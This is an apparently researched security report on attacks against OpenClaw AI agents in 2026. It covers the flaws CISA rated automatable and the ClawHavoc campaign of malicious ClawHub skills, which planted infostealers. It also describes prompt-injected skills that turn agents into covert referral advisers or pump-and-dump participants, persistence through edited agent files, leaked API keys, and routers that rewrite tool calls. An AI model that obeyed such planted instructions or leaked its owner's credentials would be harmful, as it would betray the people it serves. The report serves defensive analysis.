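To someone building a botnet, a flaw's severity matters less than whether a program can exploit it on many machines without the victims' help. CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, rates this separately, marking a flaw as "automatable" if an attacker could reliably automate the attack from finding a target to breaking in. It rated CVE-2026-25253, the Oasis Security flaw, the pairing flaw, and the two Claw Chain flaws CVE-2026-44112 and CVE-2026-44115 as not automatable.

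The flaws that CISA did rate as automatable received much less attention. They were in webhooks, web addresses at which a gateway receives messages from a chat service. A webhook has to be reachable from outside, so the gateway must check that each message comes from the service. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-44109* (2026) describes how this check failed for Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat service. If the owner had not set an encryption key, the gateway skipped the check instead of refusing the message. An outsider could then run commands without a password or a click from anyone.

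Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-28454* describes a similar flaw for Telegram that let an outsider send the agent forged messages in the name of an approved user. Joan uses Telegram, but she would have been vulnerable only if she had switched on webhook mode. According to GCVE, CISA also judged that attackers could automate the exploitation of a flaw in the BlueBubbles code for receiving iMessages, and noted that a working demonstration was public.

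| Flaw | What the attacker needs first | Severity | Automatable, according to CISA | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 (stolen token) | An owner who has logged in to the panel and opens a malicious page | 8.8 | No | 2026.1.29 |
| CVE-2026-28454 (Telegram) | A reachable gateway in webhook mode | 7.5 | Yes | 2026.2.2 |
| CVE-2026-32025 (Oasis Security) | An owner with a guessable password who opens a malicious page | 7.5 | No | 2026.2.25 |
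| CVE-2026-33579 (pairing) | The right to approve devices | 9.9 | No | 2026.3.28 |
| CVE-2026-44109 (Feishu) | A reachable Feishu webhook without an encryption key | 9.8 | Yes | 2026.4.15 |
| CVE-2026-44112 (Claw Chain) | Code running inside the sandbox | 9.6 | No | 2026.4.22 |

The Feishu flaw would have been the most useful to a botnet operator, because it gave full control and attackers could work through a list of addresses. The number of agents at risk depended on how many owners had connected Feishu without a key, and there is no count of those owners. Attackers could mass-exploit the Telegram flaw in the same way, but it gave them less control, and CISA rated its impact as partial.

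A flaw that needs a click can still produce many victims. Local gateways normally use the same address on every computer, so an attacker could prepare one malicious page for all of them and spread it through advertisements or a hacked forum. Only visitors running a vulnerable agent would be at risk. If one visitor in 10,000 ran one, a page with a million visitors would give the attacker 100 agents. On a forum for OpenClaw users, the share would be far higher. The attacker would still have to wait for people to visit, and some would update their software before they did.

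### Whether attackers used them

There is little sign that attackers exploited these flaws. In mid-June, CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited included none of the 992 OpenClaw flaws indexed by then, according to WatchStack's *openclaw*. For CVE-2026-25253, CISA recorded on 3 February that a demonstration existed. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) reported a day later that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation. Action1's *CVE-2026-44112*, which covers the Claw Chain and Feishu flaws, found no verified attacks.

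Two sources do report that attackers exploited these flaws. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253* tags the flaw as exploited but names no case. The page lists 11 items of exploit material, including some working demonstrations, which would make an attack easy to copy but do not show that one took place. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), states that attackers used the flaw reported by Oasis Security to steal data and spread malware. The entry is probably wrong. An AI system wrote its summary, and Oasis Security reported only its own laboratory test. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) shows that CISA still recorded no exploitation almost three weeks after the entry.

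The predicted likelihood of exploitation is also low. EPSS, a statistical model, estimates the chance that anyone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, not the chance that a particular agent will be compromised. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives 0.05 percent for the stolen-token flaw, while GCVE (2026) gives about 1.1 percent for the Feishu flaw in late September. This difference would be expected if attackers prefer flaws they can exploit automatically.

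An attack through the browser would be hard to detect, though. It happens inside the owner's computer, where the decoys and network sensors that record most attacks on servers would not pick it up. Before the February fix, the gateway did not log failed local guesses, and a thief with a valid token looks like the owner. A few private victims could easily have gone unnoticed, but thousands would be harder to miss, because some would have found unexplained charges or messages and somebody would have investigated.

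Attackers also had easier options. For example, Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* describes open gateways that anyone can enter without a new flaw.

### How quickly owners updated

No one appears to have published data on how quickly owners installed these fixes. The nearest evidence is from February, when SecurityScorecard found that most of the exposed instances it observed ran versions older than 2026.1.29. Some of those were probably forgotten experiments on rented servers, so owners who used their agents daily may have updated faster.

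Users had to update often to stay current. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) lists 46 affected releases after 2026.1.29, not counting test versions. All of them came out before the Claw Chain fix in late April, an average of more than one every two days.

Suppose Joan updates on the first of every month. She gets the fix for CVE-2026-25253 on 1 February, the day depthfirst published its account. She gets the Oasis Security fix and the pairing fix three days late each. The developers disclosed the Feishu flaw on 16 April and the Claw Chain flaws a week later, and she installs both fixes on 1 May. Counting only these flaws, her version had a publicly known weakness for about three weeks out of three months, though she does not use Feishu and has no sandbox for an attacker to escape. Someone who installed OpenClaw in mid-January and never updated it would have had all of these flaws.

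Updating could also introduce a new flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-43575* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one with a severity score of 9.8 that first appeared in version 2026.2.21. It let outsiders into a sandboxed agent's browser session without a password. Owners who installed the Oasis Security fix in February also got this flaw, and kept it until they updated to version 2026.4.10.

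Until the end of March, the panel showed its version number to visitors, so researchers could have measured from outside how quickly people updated. The developers then hid the number, which made it harder for attackers to find old versions and for anyone else to count them.

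## Malicious skills in the ClawHub marketplace, January to summer 2026

An attacker has to reach an agent to exploit an open panel or a software flaw, but not to use a malicious skill, because the owner installs it. Attackers began publishing such skills on ClawHub in the last week of January 2026. By 1 February, about 12 percent of the skills there were malicious.

### What a skill contains

A skill's instructions are in a text file called SKILL.md, and any scripts are in the same folder. According to *From Automation to Infection* (2026) by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, the agent reads the instructions when it needs them and then follows them. A bookkeeping skill for Joan might contain instructions for reading an invoice and a script that calculates the tax.

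A skill has the agent's permissions, so it can use stored credentials, send messages in the owner's name and write to the agent's memory, according to Snyk (2026), which sells tools for finding security flaws. In early February, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill. Nobody reviewed it first, and publishers did not have to sign their code to prove where it came from. The number of new skills had risen from fewer than 50 a day in mid-January to more than 500, too many for a small project to review.

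Meller (2026) points out in *From magic to malware* that many agents use the same skill format as OpenClaw, so a malicious skill written for one may work on another.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The first malicious skills appeared on 27 January, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026). There were 28 by 29 January, and hundreds more followed between 31 January and 2 February. The security company Koi (2026) attributed 335 skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had his OpenClaw agent audit the whole marketplace, then checked every finding himself.

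The attackers presented most of the skills as tools that early users of agents might want. Koi counted 111 presented as cryptocurrency tools, 57 as tools for YouTube videos and 34 as trading bots for the betting site Polymarket. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. (A related trick is to register names that language models invent.) The attackers also published many copies of the same skill with random letters after the name, so removing one left the others in place.

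Suppose Martin's laptop is a Mac, and he installs a skill that promises to summarise videos.

1. The skill's documentation is long and professional. A section on prerequisites tells him that the skill won't work until he installs a helper program. This is untrue.
2. A link takes him to a text-sharing site, where he finds a command to paste into the Mac's command line. Most of the command is encoded, so he can't read what it does. When he runs it, it displays a harmless-looking web address to reassure him.
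3. The command decodes itself and fetches a script from the attacker's server. The script downloads a program, removes the mark that macOS puts on downloaded files, and starts the program. Without that mark, Apple's built-in malware check does not examine it.
4. The program displays a fake request for his system password. It then copies his saved passwords, browser sessions, cryptocurrency wallets and documents, and sends them to the attacker.

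Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive, with the password in the instructions. The password kept antivirus software from looking inside.

Koi and VirusTotal identified the Mac program as Atomic macOS Stealer, an infostealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Trend Micro, an antivirus company, reports that it also steals Apple Notes and VPN profiles. OpenSourceMalware thought its sample was a new strain of a different infostealer, NovaStealer. That sample was probably Atomic too, because it came from the same server and was the same size, to the byte, as a sample that another team identified as Atomic. Martin has to replace every password and key on the laptop in either case.

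The campaign did not exploit any flaw in OpenClaw, so no update would have protected him. The skill itself contained only text, which left antivirus software little to detect. When VirusTotal ran one of these skills through its antivirus programs, none flagged it.

It is unclear how often the attackers fooled people and how often they fooled agents. In *ClawHavoc*, Antiy CERT, the response team of a Chinese antivirus company, treats the campaign as ClickFix, a type of fraud in which a page persuades someone to paste in a command as a repair or setup step. The team argues that engineers are especially vulnerable because they constantly install helper programs. But Meller found a page that seemed designed to make the agent run the command. By default, OpenClaw runs commands without asking, so Martin's agent could have completed the steps while he was away. Even an agent that could not run commands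 might have told him that the steps were the normal way to install the skill.

With a few skills, the attacker did not need to persuade anyone. Koi found two that offered working searches of Polymarket, but one line hidden among hundreds of lines of ordinary code gave the attacker a live command line on the owner's machine. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) reports that this line ran even if the agent opened the script only to read its help text. Another skill fetched real weather data but also sent the agent's file of API keys to an outside address. ClawHavoc's malware was for Windows and Macs, but these skills could also have worked on Linux, which most rented servers run.

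### How many skills were malicious

Several teams counted malicious skills in early February, with totals from 49 to 1,184. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leveraged Hugging Face and ClawHub With 575+ Malicious Skills* reports a count by the security company Acronis. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a count by the antivirus company Bitdefender. *ClawdPwned* is an academic audit, and OpenClaw's own figure is from June.

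| Who counted | Date (2026) | Malicious | Out of | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 | 2,857 | Skills, including 335 from ClawHavoc |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | 386 | Not given | Skills from seven accounts |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | 1,184 | Not given | Packages ever published, from 12 accounts |
| Acronis (Cyber Security News) | Not given | 575 | Not given | Skills from 13 accounts |
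| Bitdefender (Unit 42) | Early February | About 17% | Not given | Share of the skills it analysed |
| Snyk | 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | Skills that its staff confirmed by hand |
| *ClawdPwned* | Not given | 49 | 2,556 | Skills that were "likely malicious" |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | Running total |
| OpenClaw | June | 206 | 67,453 | Verdicts of the marketplace's own screening |

Koi's and OpenSourceMalware's counts are easy to reconcile because they were made two days apart, while the attackers were still uploading skills. OpenSourceMalware describes its 386 skills as the second wave alone, but its breakdown by account includes the first wave's publishers in that total, so 386 is probably its count for both waves.

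Antiy's figure of 1,184 packages is much higher, probably because it counted most skills twice. Antiy counted packages in the marketplace's historical archive, where a skill with two versions could appear as two packages. It attributes 677 packages to the most active account and 390 to the next, while Acronis attributes 334 and 199 skills to the same accounts, almost exactly half as many. VirusTotal and OpenSourceMalware also found between 310 and 360 skills for the first account. If Antiy did count most skills twice, its packages amount to about 600 skills, close to Acronis's total.

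The second account, which published about a third of the skills in Acronis's count, does not appear in OpenSourceMalware's list. Either the early counts missed its skills or the account became active later. Together, the two accounts published more than 90 percent of the malicious skills that Acronis found, and one person could have run both.

Bitdefender's 17 percent is hard to compare with the other figures without knowing which skills Bitdefender analysed. The gap between it and Koi's 12 percent is small enough that they could both be correct, since the share was changing daily.

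Snyk's audit is the one people most often misread, because it covered both malicious and insecure skills. A malicious skill is one whose publisher means to harm the user, while an insecure skill has a flaw that someone else could exploit. It might expose an API key, a flaw that a separate Snyk report (2026) found in 283 skills, or it might have the agent read web pages that strangers can edit. The audit found at least one security problem in 1,467 skills, or 36.8 percent. Snyk's headline called these "1467 Malicious Payloads", which contradicts the article.

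Snyk found critical problems in 534 skills, or 13.4 percent, and most of these were probably malware rather than careless work. Snyk used "critical" for prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads, and suspicious downloads alone appeared in 10.9 percent of skills, or about 430. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later account of the same audit, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues report that the data covered every skill ever hosted on ClawHub up to 3 February, so it should have included most of ClawHavoc, in which every skill involved a suspicious download. The 76 confirmed cases are a minimum, because they include only skills that someone at Snyk had checked.

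In early February, about one in ten ClawHub skills was malicious. The share fell as honest publishers joined and the marketplace removed the worst accounts. OpenClaw's June figure works out to 0.3 percent, but it includes only the malicious skills that the marketplace's screening detected.

### Downloads and victims

The malicious skills had about 29,000 downloads across three reported counts. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 for the most active account. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake copy of ClawHub's command-line tool that had 7,743 downloads when the marketplace removed it on 3 February. Antiy counted 14,285 for 60 packages from a third account.

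The number of people who lost anything may be far smaller than the number of downloads. Security researchers and automated scanners download skills in bulk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate the counts, and attackers had a good reason to, because many people would have taken a skill's popularity as a sign that it was safe. Meller found that the most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time delivered an infostealer. Downloading most of these skills also did no harm unless a person or an agent then ran the command.

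No one appears to have published a count of victims, and someone whose wallet is emptied may not connect the theft with a video tool they installed a week earlier. There is some indirect evidence that the attacks worked, because Unit 42 found that new skills were still directing people to ClawHavoc's server more than three months after researchers had exposed it. The operators would have had little reason to continue if nobody had fallen for the attacks, though continuing took very little effort.

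Unlike botnet software, an infostealer also doesn't need to stay on the machine or receive commands after it has sent off what it finds. ClawHavoc's operators could therefore have obtained thousands of credentials without gaining lasting control of any agent. But Unit 42 describes fake updater skills that also set up a scheduled task on the computer, which kept contacting the attacker's server after the owner had removed the skill.

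### Skills that make the agent work for someone else

ClawHavoc mostly used the agent just to get ordinary malware onto a computer. Other skills contain no malware and make the agent itself do what the attacker wants. Unit 42 studied ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked, including two of this kind.

One skill posed as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever the owner asked about banks, brokers or exchanges, the skill first had the agent download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. Each product had a referral link, which pays a commission to whoever supplied it, and the skill required the agent to always use those links. To the owner, the result looked like impartial advice from their own assistant. The publisher could change the list at any time, including by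 adding a fake bank.

The other skill used many agents at once, telling each to pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. When enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new joke token at its lowest price before giving the agents any. The token then went on public sale, where outsiders could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand and the operator could sell at a profit. Unit 42 describes this as the first documented use of a network of agents for a pump-and-dump scheme, in which insiders push up a price and then sell to latecomers.

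Unit 42 calls the agents in this scheme a botnet. One operator did get different people's agents to act together using only written instructions. But Unit 42 does not report how many agents took part or how much money they paid in. The skill could work only with agents that had a wallet to spend from, and some owners may have joined to speculate. The operator controlled the agents only for this purpose, and an owner could leave by deleting the skill.

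Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills. All of them contained malicious code, and 91 percent also contained prompt injection. According to Snyk, the injected text prepares the agent to accept the code, for example by telling it that security warnings are only part of a test. Anyone who can write persuasively can produce such text, and a scanner that looks only for dangerous code misses it.

### What remains after the owner deletes a skill

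When Joan deletes a skill, she removes its folder, but anything the skill wrote elsewhere stays, including lines it added to the files that the gateway loads into every session.

VirusTotal found a skill billed as "the first AI religion". Its installer added reminders to two of those files, SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. The publisher described the skill as a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread among agents. A hostile publisher could use the same method to add a line telling the agent to run all commands without asking, and the agent would keep obeying it after Joan deleted the skill.

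A third file, HEARTBEAT.md, lists tasks that the agent carries out at regular intervals without a request from its owner. VirusTotal describes a skill, apparently an art project, that used this file to have agents contact its server every four hours for new instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a similar mechanism on a larger scale in the skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, which told agents to fetch new versions of their instructions from Moltbook's server. Owners installed the skill voluntarily, and it created a working command channel through which whoever controlled the server could have changed the behaviour of every agent with the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present this as a risk and do not report any misuse.

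Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* tested how a harmless skill could turn into an attack in this way. OpenClaw labels text from web pages and emails as untrusted, which makes the agent less likely to obey it, but doesn't label files in the agent's own folder. The test skill asked the owner to add one line to HEARTBEAT.md telling the agent to run a maintenance routine, which included applying updates from the skill's public repository. The researchers later changed the update notes to tell the agent to send out its configuration file. The agent read this instruction in its own folder, where it looked like part of a trusted routine.

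OpenClaw's developers did not accept this as a vulnerability. They replied that an owner who lets the agent follow another person's routine has chosen to trust that person. This is consistent with how they treat the agent's files in general, but it expects a lot of owners. Even if Joan reads a routine and decides that it is harmless, she can't judge instructions that its author might add later.

To clean up after a malicious skill, Joan would have to compare all of these files with copies from before she installed it. ClawHub's review of *Agent Soul System*, a skill for editing persona files, recommends keeping such copies, showing the owner every change and asking for approval. Even SecureClaw, a skill meant to make agents safer, may leave some of its directives behind after the owner uninstalls it, according to OpenClaw's review.

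Joan should also check the computer itself. VirusTotal found a weather skill that tried to add the attacker's key to the server's list of accepted login keys. On a server that accepts remote logins, the attacker could then have returned at any time, even after Joan deleted the agent and changed all her passwords.

### How ClawHub responded

ClawHub was slow to remove malicious skills at first. OpenSourceMalware tried several times to reach Steinberger and ClawHub's administrators, and reported on 3 February that most of the malicious skills were still available in the project's public archive on GitHub. According to Antiy, the project announced the same day that it had removed the skills by hand. Two days later, eight of Snyk's 76 confirmed skills were still on ClawHub, as were the 60 packages Antiy had counted from a single account. A Snyk engineer also found a copy of the fake command-line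 tool, under a slightly different name, within hours of the original's removal.

Steinberger then let users report skills, and ClawHub automatically hides any skill that three people report. This helps against a single bad skill that people have noticed, but it was poorly suited to stopping an account that published hundreds in a weekend. Someone with three accounts could also use it to hide an honest competitor's skill.

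Later in February, ClawHub began scanning every new skill with VirusTotal. According to OpenClaw, VirusTotal first checks whether the package is already in its database. If not, a language model reads the whole skill and summarises what it would actually do. ClawHub approves skills that the model classifies as benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged in its announcement that a carefully written prompt injection would not appear in a database of known threats. O'Reilly, who had found the open control panels in January, joined as lead security adviser.

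The scans also missed simpler attacks. In mid-May, Unit 42 found two skills for users of TradingView, a stock-charting site, that used ClawHavoc's trick almost unchanged: an invented prerequisite, a link to a text-sharing site and an encoded command that installed an infostealer. ClawHub's screening had passed one and given no verdict on the other. A third skill hid its malicious command at the start of a text file and then added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had exposed this skill in March, but it was still available two months later. ClawHub deleted all five skills that Unit 42 reported and banned their publishers.

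In June, ClawHub added a third scanner, made by the chip company NVIDIA. An AI agent now bases its final verdict on each skill on the results of VirusTotal, NVIDIA's scanner and ClawHub's own code checks. OpenClaw published the results for 67,453 skills. All three scanners flagged only 468 of them, or 0.7 percent, though the developers had expected the scanners to agree on most skills. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the agent judged malicious, while NVIDIA's scanner flagged 14.

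OpenClaw's explanation that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk is reasonable, but it is hard to tell from the figures how many malicious skills get through. The agent receives VirusTotal's result before it decides, so the two are likely to agree. A skill that fooled the agent would not be among the 206. The agent also labelled 25,504 skills, or 38 percent, suspicious. Warnings on that many skills give Joan little help in choosing one, and she may learn to ignore them.

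### Skills that change after inspection

The later findings show a weakness in any marketplace that inspects skills only at publication. They mostly concern marketplaces other than ClawHub, so they don't show whether ClawHub's screening improved after June.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs a June test in which a security company published a harmless-looking skill that directed the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address. After the skill passed every check, the company replaced the text at that address. ClawHub's daily scans might not catch such a change, because the package stays the same.

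Criminals were using a similar delay by August. The security company Zenity (2026) reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how one group copied existing skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the web company Vercel, and gave the copies similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once they had attracted enough downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and send them out.

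One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. Installs are not a count of people, and Zenity could not say how many users had lost credentials. Still, the figure suggests that popularity is poor protection, although in February Snyk had found no critical problems in the 100 most used skills on the same registry. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one had to delete it themselves.

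In November the security company AIR Security described a campaign it called TrojanPony, which had been running since July. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) explains that the attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. Each contained a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, with a valid digital signature, which loaded a malicious file from the same folder and installed a password stealer. One of the skills was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans, as Zahn also reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*.

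AIR Security still found the malware in 487 public repositories on 26 November, although the attacker's original account was gone by then. Of these, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users make of someone else's project, rather than separate attacks. The attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to add the malware to another 20, which belonged to real developers.

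## Leaked keys and stolen model access, December 2025 to August 2026

As an agent works, it copies keys into files, chats and other companies' services, so its owner can lose credentials even without installing malware or leaving a control panel open. Thieves had a market for such keys before OpenClaw existed.

### Keys in plain text

OpenClaw's plain-text configuration file held Joan's API key because the gateway has to send the key with every request to the model. Fogel and Cohen traced the code that displays this configuration back to its first version and found that it had never hidden secrets. That was reasonable as long as only Joan could log in, but it meant that one failed check exposed all her keys.

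More copies of API keys build up over time. According to Ying and colleagues, OpenClaw often stores an agent's working notes, including raw API keys, in unencrypted text files or small databases. A planted instruction could make the agent read its own memory folder and send out the contents. Encrypting the configuration file would not protect these copies.

Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) found that 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7.1 percent, contained unsafe instructions for handling secrets. The skills were not malicious, but their developers had treated the agent like an ordinary script, which sends a key straight from a file to the service that needs it. When an agent follows a skill's instruction to put a key into a request, the model has to write out the key, which then passes through the model provider's computers and stays in the transcript.

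One skill gave the agent its own email address. It told the agent to save the key in its memory and send the owner an inbox link that contained the key. A shopping skill asked for the owner's card number and security code and, with permission, saved the full card details for next time. It told buyers that the shopping service never saw their card, which may have been true, but the model provider did see it. Another skill exported past conversations without removing secrets, so it could copy a key from an old transcript into a document that the owner might share.

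A safer design keeps the key out of the model's context. The model outputs a request to make a purchase or send an email, and a separate program adds the key. An attacker who hijacked the agent could still misuse the service, but could not get the agent to reveal the key.

Snyk counted unsafe instructions, not stolen keys, so its figure does not show how many owners lost anything. The 7.1 percent may also cover more than one marketplace. Snyk's report on leaky skills says the 3,984 skills were all of ClawHub, but Snyk elsewhere describes a collection of the same size as coming from both ClawHub and skills.sh.

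### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook, the social network for agents, exposed the keys of all its registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how its researchers browsed the site on 31 January 2026 and within minutes found a database key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Websites that use this kind of database normally publish such a key, and rules in the database limit what each visitor can read or change. Moltbook had not set up those rules, so the key gave access to the whole database. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. O'Reilly, who had found the open control panels a week earlier, independently found the same mistake.

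The database held API keys for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. About 17,000 people owned those agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register a million agents with a short script, and Fortune (2026) quoted Wiz's Gal Nagli as saying that the site had no way to check whether an account belonged to an agent or to a person with a script. Many of the accounts probably had no working agent behind them.

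Moltbook uses an agent's key to verify that a post or message comes from that agent. Someone with the key for Joan's agent could post and send private messages in its name, and the leak would have let one person take over 1.5 million accounts this way. The keys would not have let that person command the agents through their owners' gateways, which do not accept Moltbook keys. Wiz describes no way to use a key to run commands on an owner's computer or read an owner's mail.

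The database also exposed private messages in which some agents had sent each other OpenAI keys, and a thief could have tried those keys elsewhere. Wiz found that anyone could edit existing posts, and confirmed this by changing one. An attacker could have added a prompt injection to a popular post and waited for agents to read it. How many agents would have obeyed depends on their models and permissions, which Wiz did not test.

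Moltbook fixed the last flaw a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. The first repair hid the agents' keys but left posts open to editing for another 75 minutes. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed and does not say whether anyone else had copied the keys before the repair.

### An infostealer takes an agent's files

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported finding OpenClaw files among the data stolen from one victim. The malware had copied the main configuration file, which contained the gateway token, and SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, the agent's memory files and a file containing the device's private key.

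Losing the private key along with the gateway token is more serious than losing the token alone, because an approved device uses the key to prove its identity. A thief with both might avoid the approval that new devices need, a possibility Hudson Rock raises but did not test. The thief would also need to reach the gateway. Joan's is on a public server, but Martin's accepts connections only from his own laptop, so the stolen files alone would not let an outsider command his agent.

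Hudson Rock wrote that infostealers had begun to harvest the "souls" of AI agents. A stolen copy of SOUL.md gives no control over the agent, because an attacker has to write to the original to change the agent's behaviour. The memory files are more useful to a thief because they may describe the owner's work, contacts and appointments, which would help someone write a convincing fraudulent message.

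This is one infection, by malware that was not designed for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer that has existed since 2018. It collected files by type and folder name. Other general-purpose infostealers could take an agent's files the same way, even if their operators had never heard of OpenClaw, so there were probably more victims than the one Hudson Rock found. The ClawHavoc campaign's malware also copied documents, and its victims were people who used agents. Hudson Rock expected criminals to add modules specifically for agents, as they had for Chrome and Telegram.

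### What a stolen key is worth

The security company Sysdig says it coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for the use of stolen cloud credentials to run expensive models (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). It calculated then that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. By 2025 the practice had become an organised black market.

A reseller usually keeps the stolen keys and sells access to them through a router, a server between customers and model providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how routers work, including legitimate ones:

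1. The customer's program sends a request to the router with a key that the router's operator issued.
2. The router picks one of the provider accounts it manages and adds that account's key.
3. It forwards the request, passes the answer back and records how much the customer used.

If one stolen key stops working, the router can switch to another without the customer noticing.

*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace selling model access at 40 to 60 percent below the official price. Suppose Joan has capped her model account at $100 a month, or about $3.33 a day. If a thief resells the whole allowance at those discounts, her key brings in between $1.33 and $2 a day.

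| Stolen access | Value per day at full price | Resale income per day |
|---|---|---|
| One key capped at $100 a month | $3.33 | $1.33 to $2 |
| 10,000 such keys | $33,333 | $13,333 to $20,000 |
| One account without a cap, in Sysdig's worst case of 2024 | $46,000 | $18,400 to $27,600 |

The income from 10,000 keys is a maximum, because owners like Joan use part of their own allowances, some keys will already have stopped working, and the reseller has to find customers for $1 million worth of access a month. Since a key could stop working at any time, the thief has a reason to use up the whole allowance in an afternoon, earning $40 to $60. Joan's agent would then stop until the next month unless she raised the cap.

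At these prices, a single large company account without a cap could be worth more than 10,000 personal keys like Joan's. This helps explain why many of the attackers observed in 2026 targeted servers that hold company keys. Personal keys could still be worth stealing if one malicious skill or automated scan collected thousands of them at little cost.

Demand for cheap model access is strong. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the trade in such access partly to high prices and partly to restrictions by country. Researchers in China, for example, cannot officially use some leading models. Providers' terms forbid reselling keys, but a low price does not prove that the seller stole them.

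*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free chat websites and trial offers into APIs for other programs. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93 percent of the projects had appeared in 2026. Most copied the requests that a provider's own website or app would send. On about a fifth of the routes to a model, the software could choose between several accounts, which lets a user get around the free limit on each. Almost all the providers forbid at least one of these practices, but none of the practices requires a stolen key. This free access competes with stolen access and probably lowers its price.

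### The risk to the buyer's agent

The operator of a cheap router can read everything a connected agent sends, including private files and search results, because the router has to decrypt each request before forwarding it. The operator can also change the answers sent back to the agent.

Suppose Martin buys discounted access for his agent and asks it to tidy a folder. The model returns a tool call to list the files. The router replaces it with one that downloads and runs a program, and Martin's gateway carries it out because it appears to come from the model. The attacker needs neither the gateway token nor a flaw in OpenClaw. The provider's safety training does not help, because the router changes the tool call after the model has answered.

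According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), Liu and colleagues found malicious routers in use that could alter tool calls or steal secrets. This doesn't show that anyone has used a router to direct many agents together, but the operator of a popular router could do so by sending the same command to each customer's agent the next time it called the model. Martin could avoid the risk by buying access directly from the provider, or reduce it by requiring his approval for commands and running tools in a sandbox.

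### Open model servers and the people looking for them

Some people run models on their own hardware, often with a program called Ollama. By default, it has no password and accepts connections only from the same computer. If the owner changes one setting so that other machines can connect, anyone who finds the server can use its models while the owner pays for the electricity or the rented machine.

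The most common figure for such servers, 175,000, is a total from 293 days of scanning. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, found 175,108 different hosts in that time, but 36 percent of them appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Clark and others later cited the total as if all the hosts were online together. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) gives a Shodan count of nearly 20,000, which is close to the size of that core. An attacker looking for servers to use on a given day would probably have had about 20,000 to choose from.

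SentinelLABS also found that nearly half of the hosts supported tool calls. The model only requests a tool call and another program has to carry it out, so SentinelLABS overstated the danger when it described these hosts as able to execute code. If an attacker sends requests to an open Ollama server, the tools run on the attacker's machine. The server is at risk only if it also has software that acts on the model's output, or a flaw that lets the attacker run commands.

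Cohen and Fogel, who also ran the decoy OpenClaw gateway described earlier, set up another decoy that imitated badly configured AI servers. Over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026 it recorded 35,000 attack sessions. (They also give an average of 972 a day, which would mean about 36 days.)

They named one operation Bizarre Bazaar and described it as a three-stage supply chain. Automated scanners looked for open model servers. Two to eight hours after a scan, computers linked to a marketplace tested the servers, tried placeholder keys such as those in documentation, and checked which models were available and how good their answers were. The marketplace then offered access to more than 30 providers. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

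Cohen and Fogel traced both the testing and the marketplace to the same infrastructure and to a person who used the alias Hecker, so the link between the two is well supported. It is less clear where the marketplace got the access it sold. Open Ollama servers mostly offer models that anyone can download, so they could not have supplied access to 30 commercial providers. Much of the access probably came from stolen keys, company servers with keys on them, or free accounts.

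Bizarre Bazaar accounted for only some of the 35,000 sessions. By late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find MCP servers, programs that offer tools to AI models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. These servers may give access to files, databases or a command line, so an intruder could use one to go further into a company's network. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between the two campaigns.

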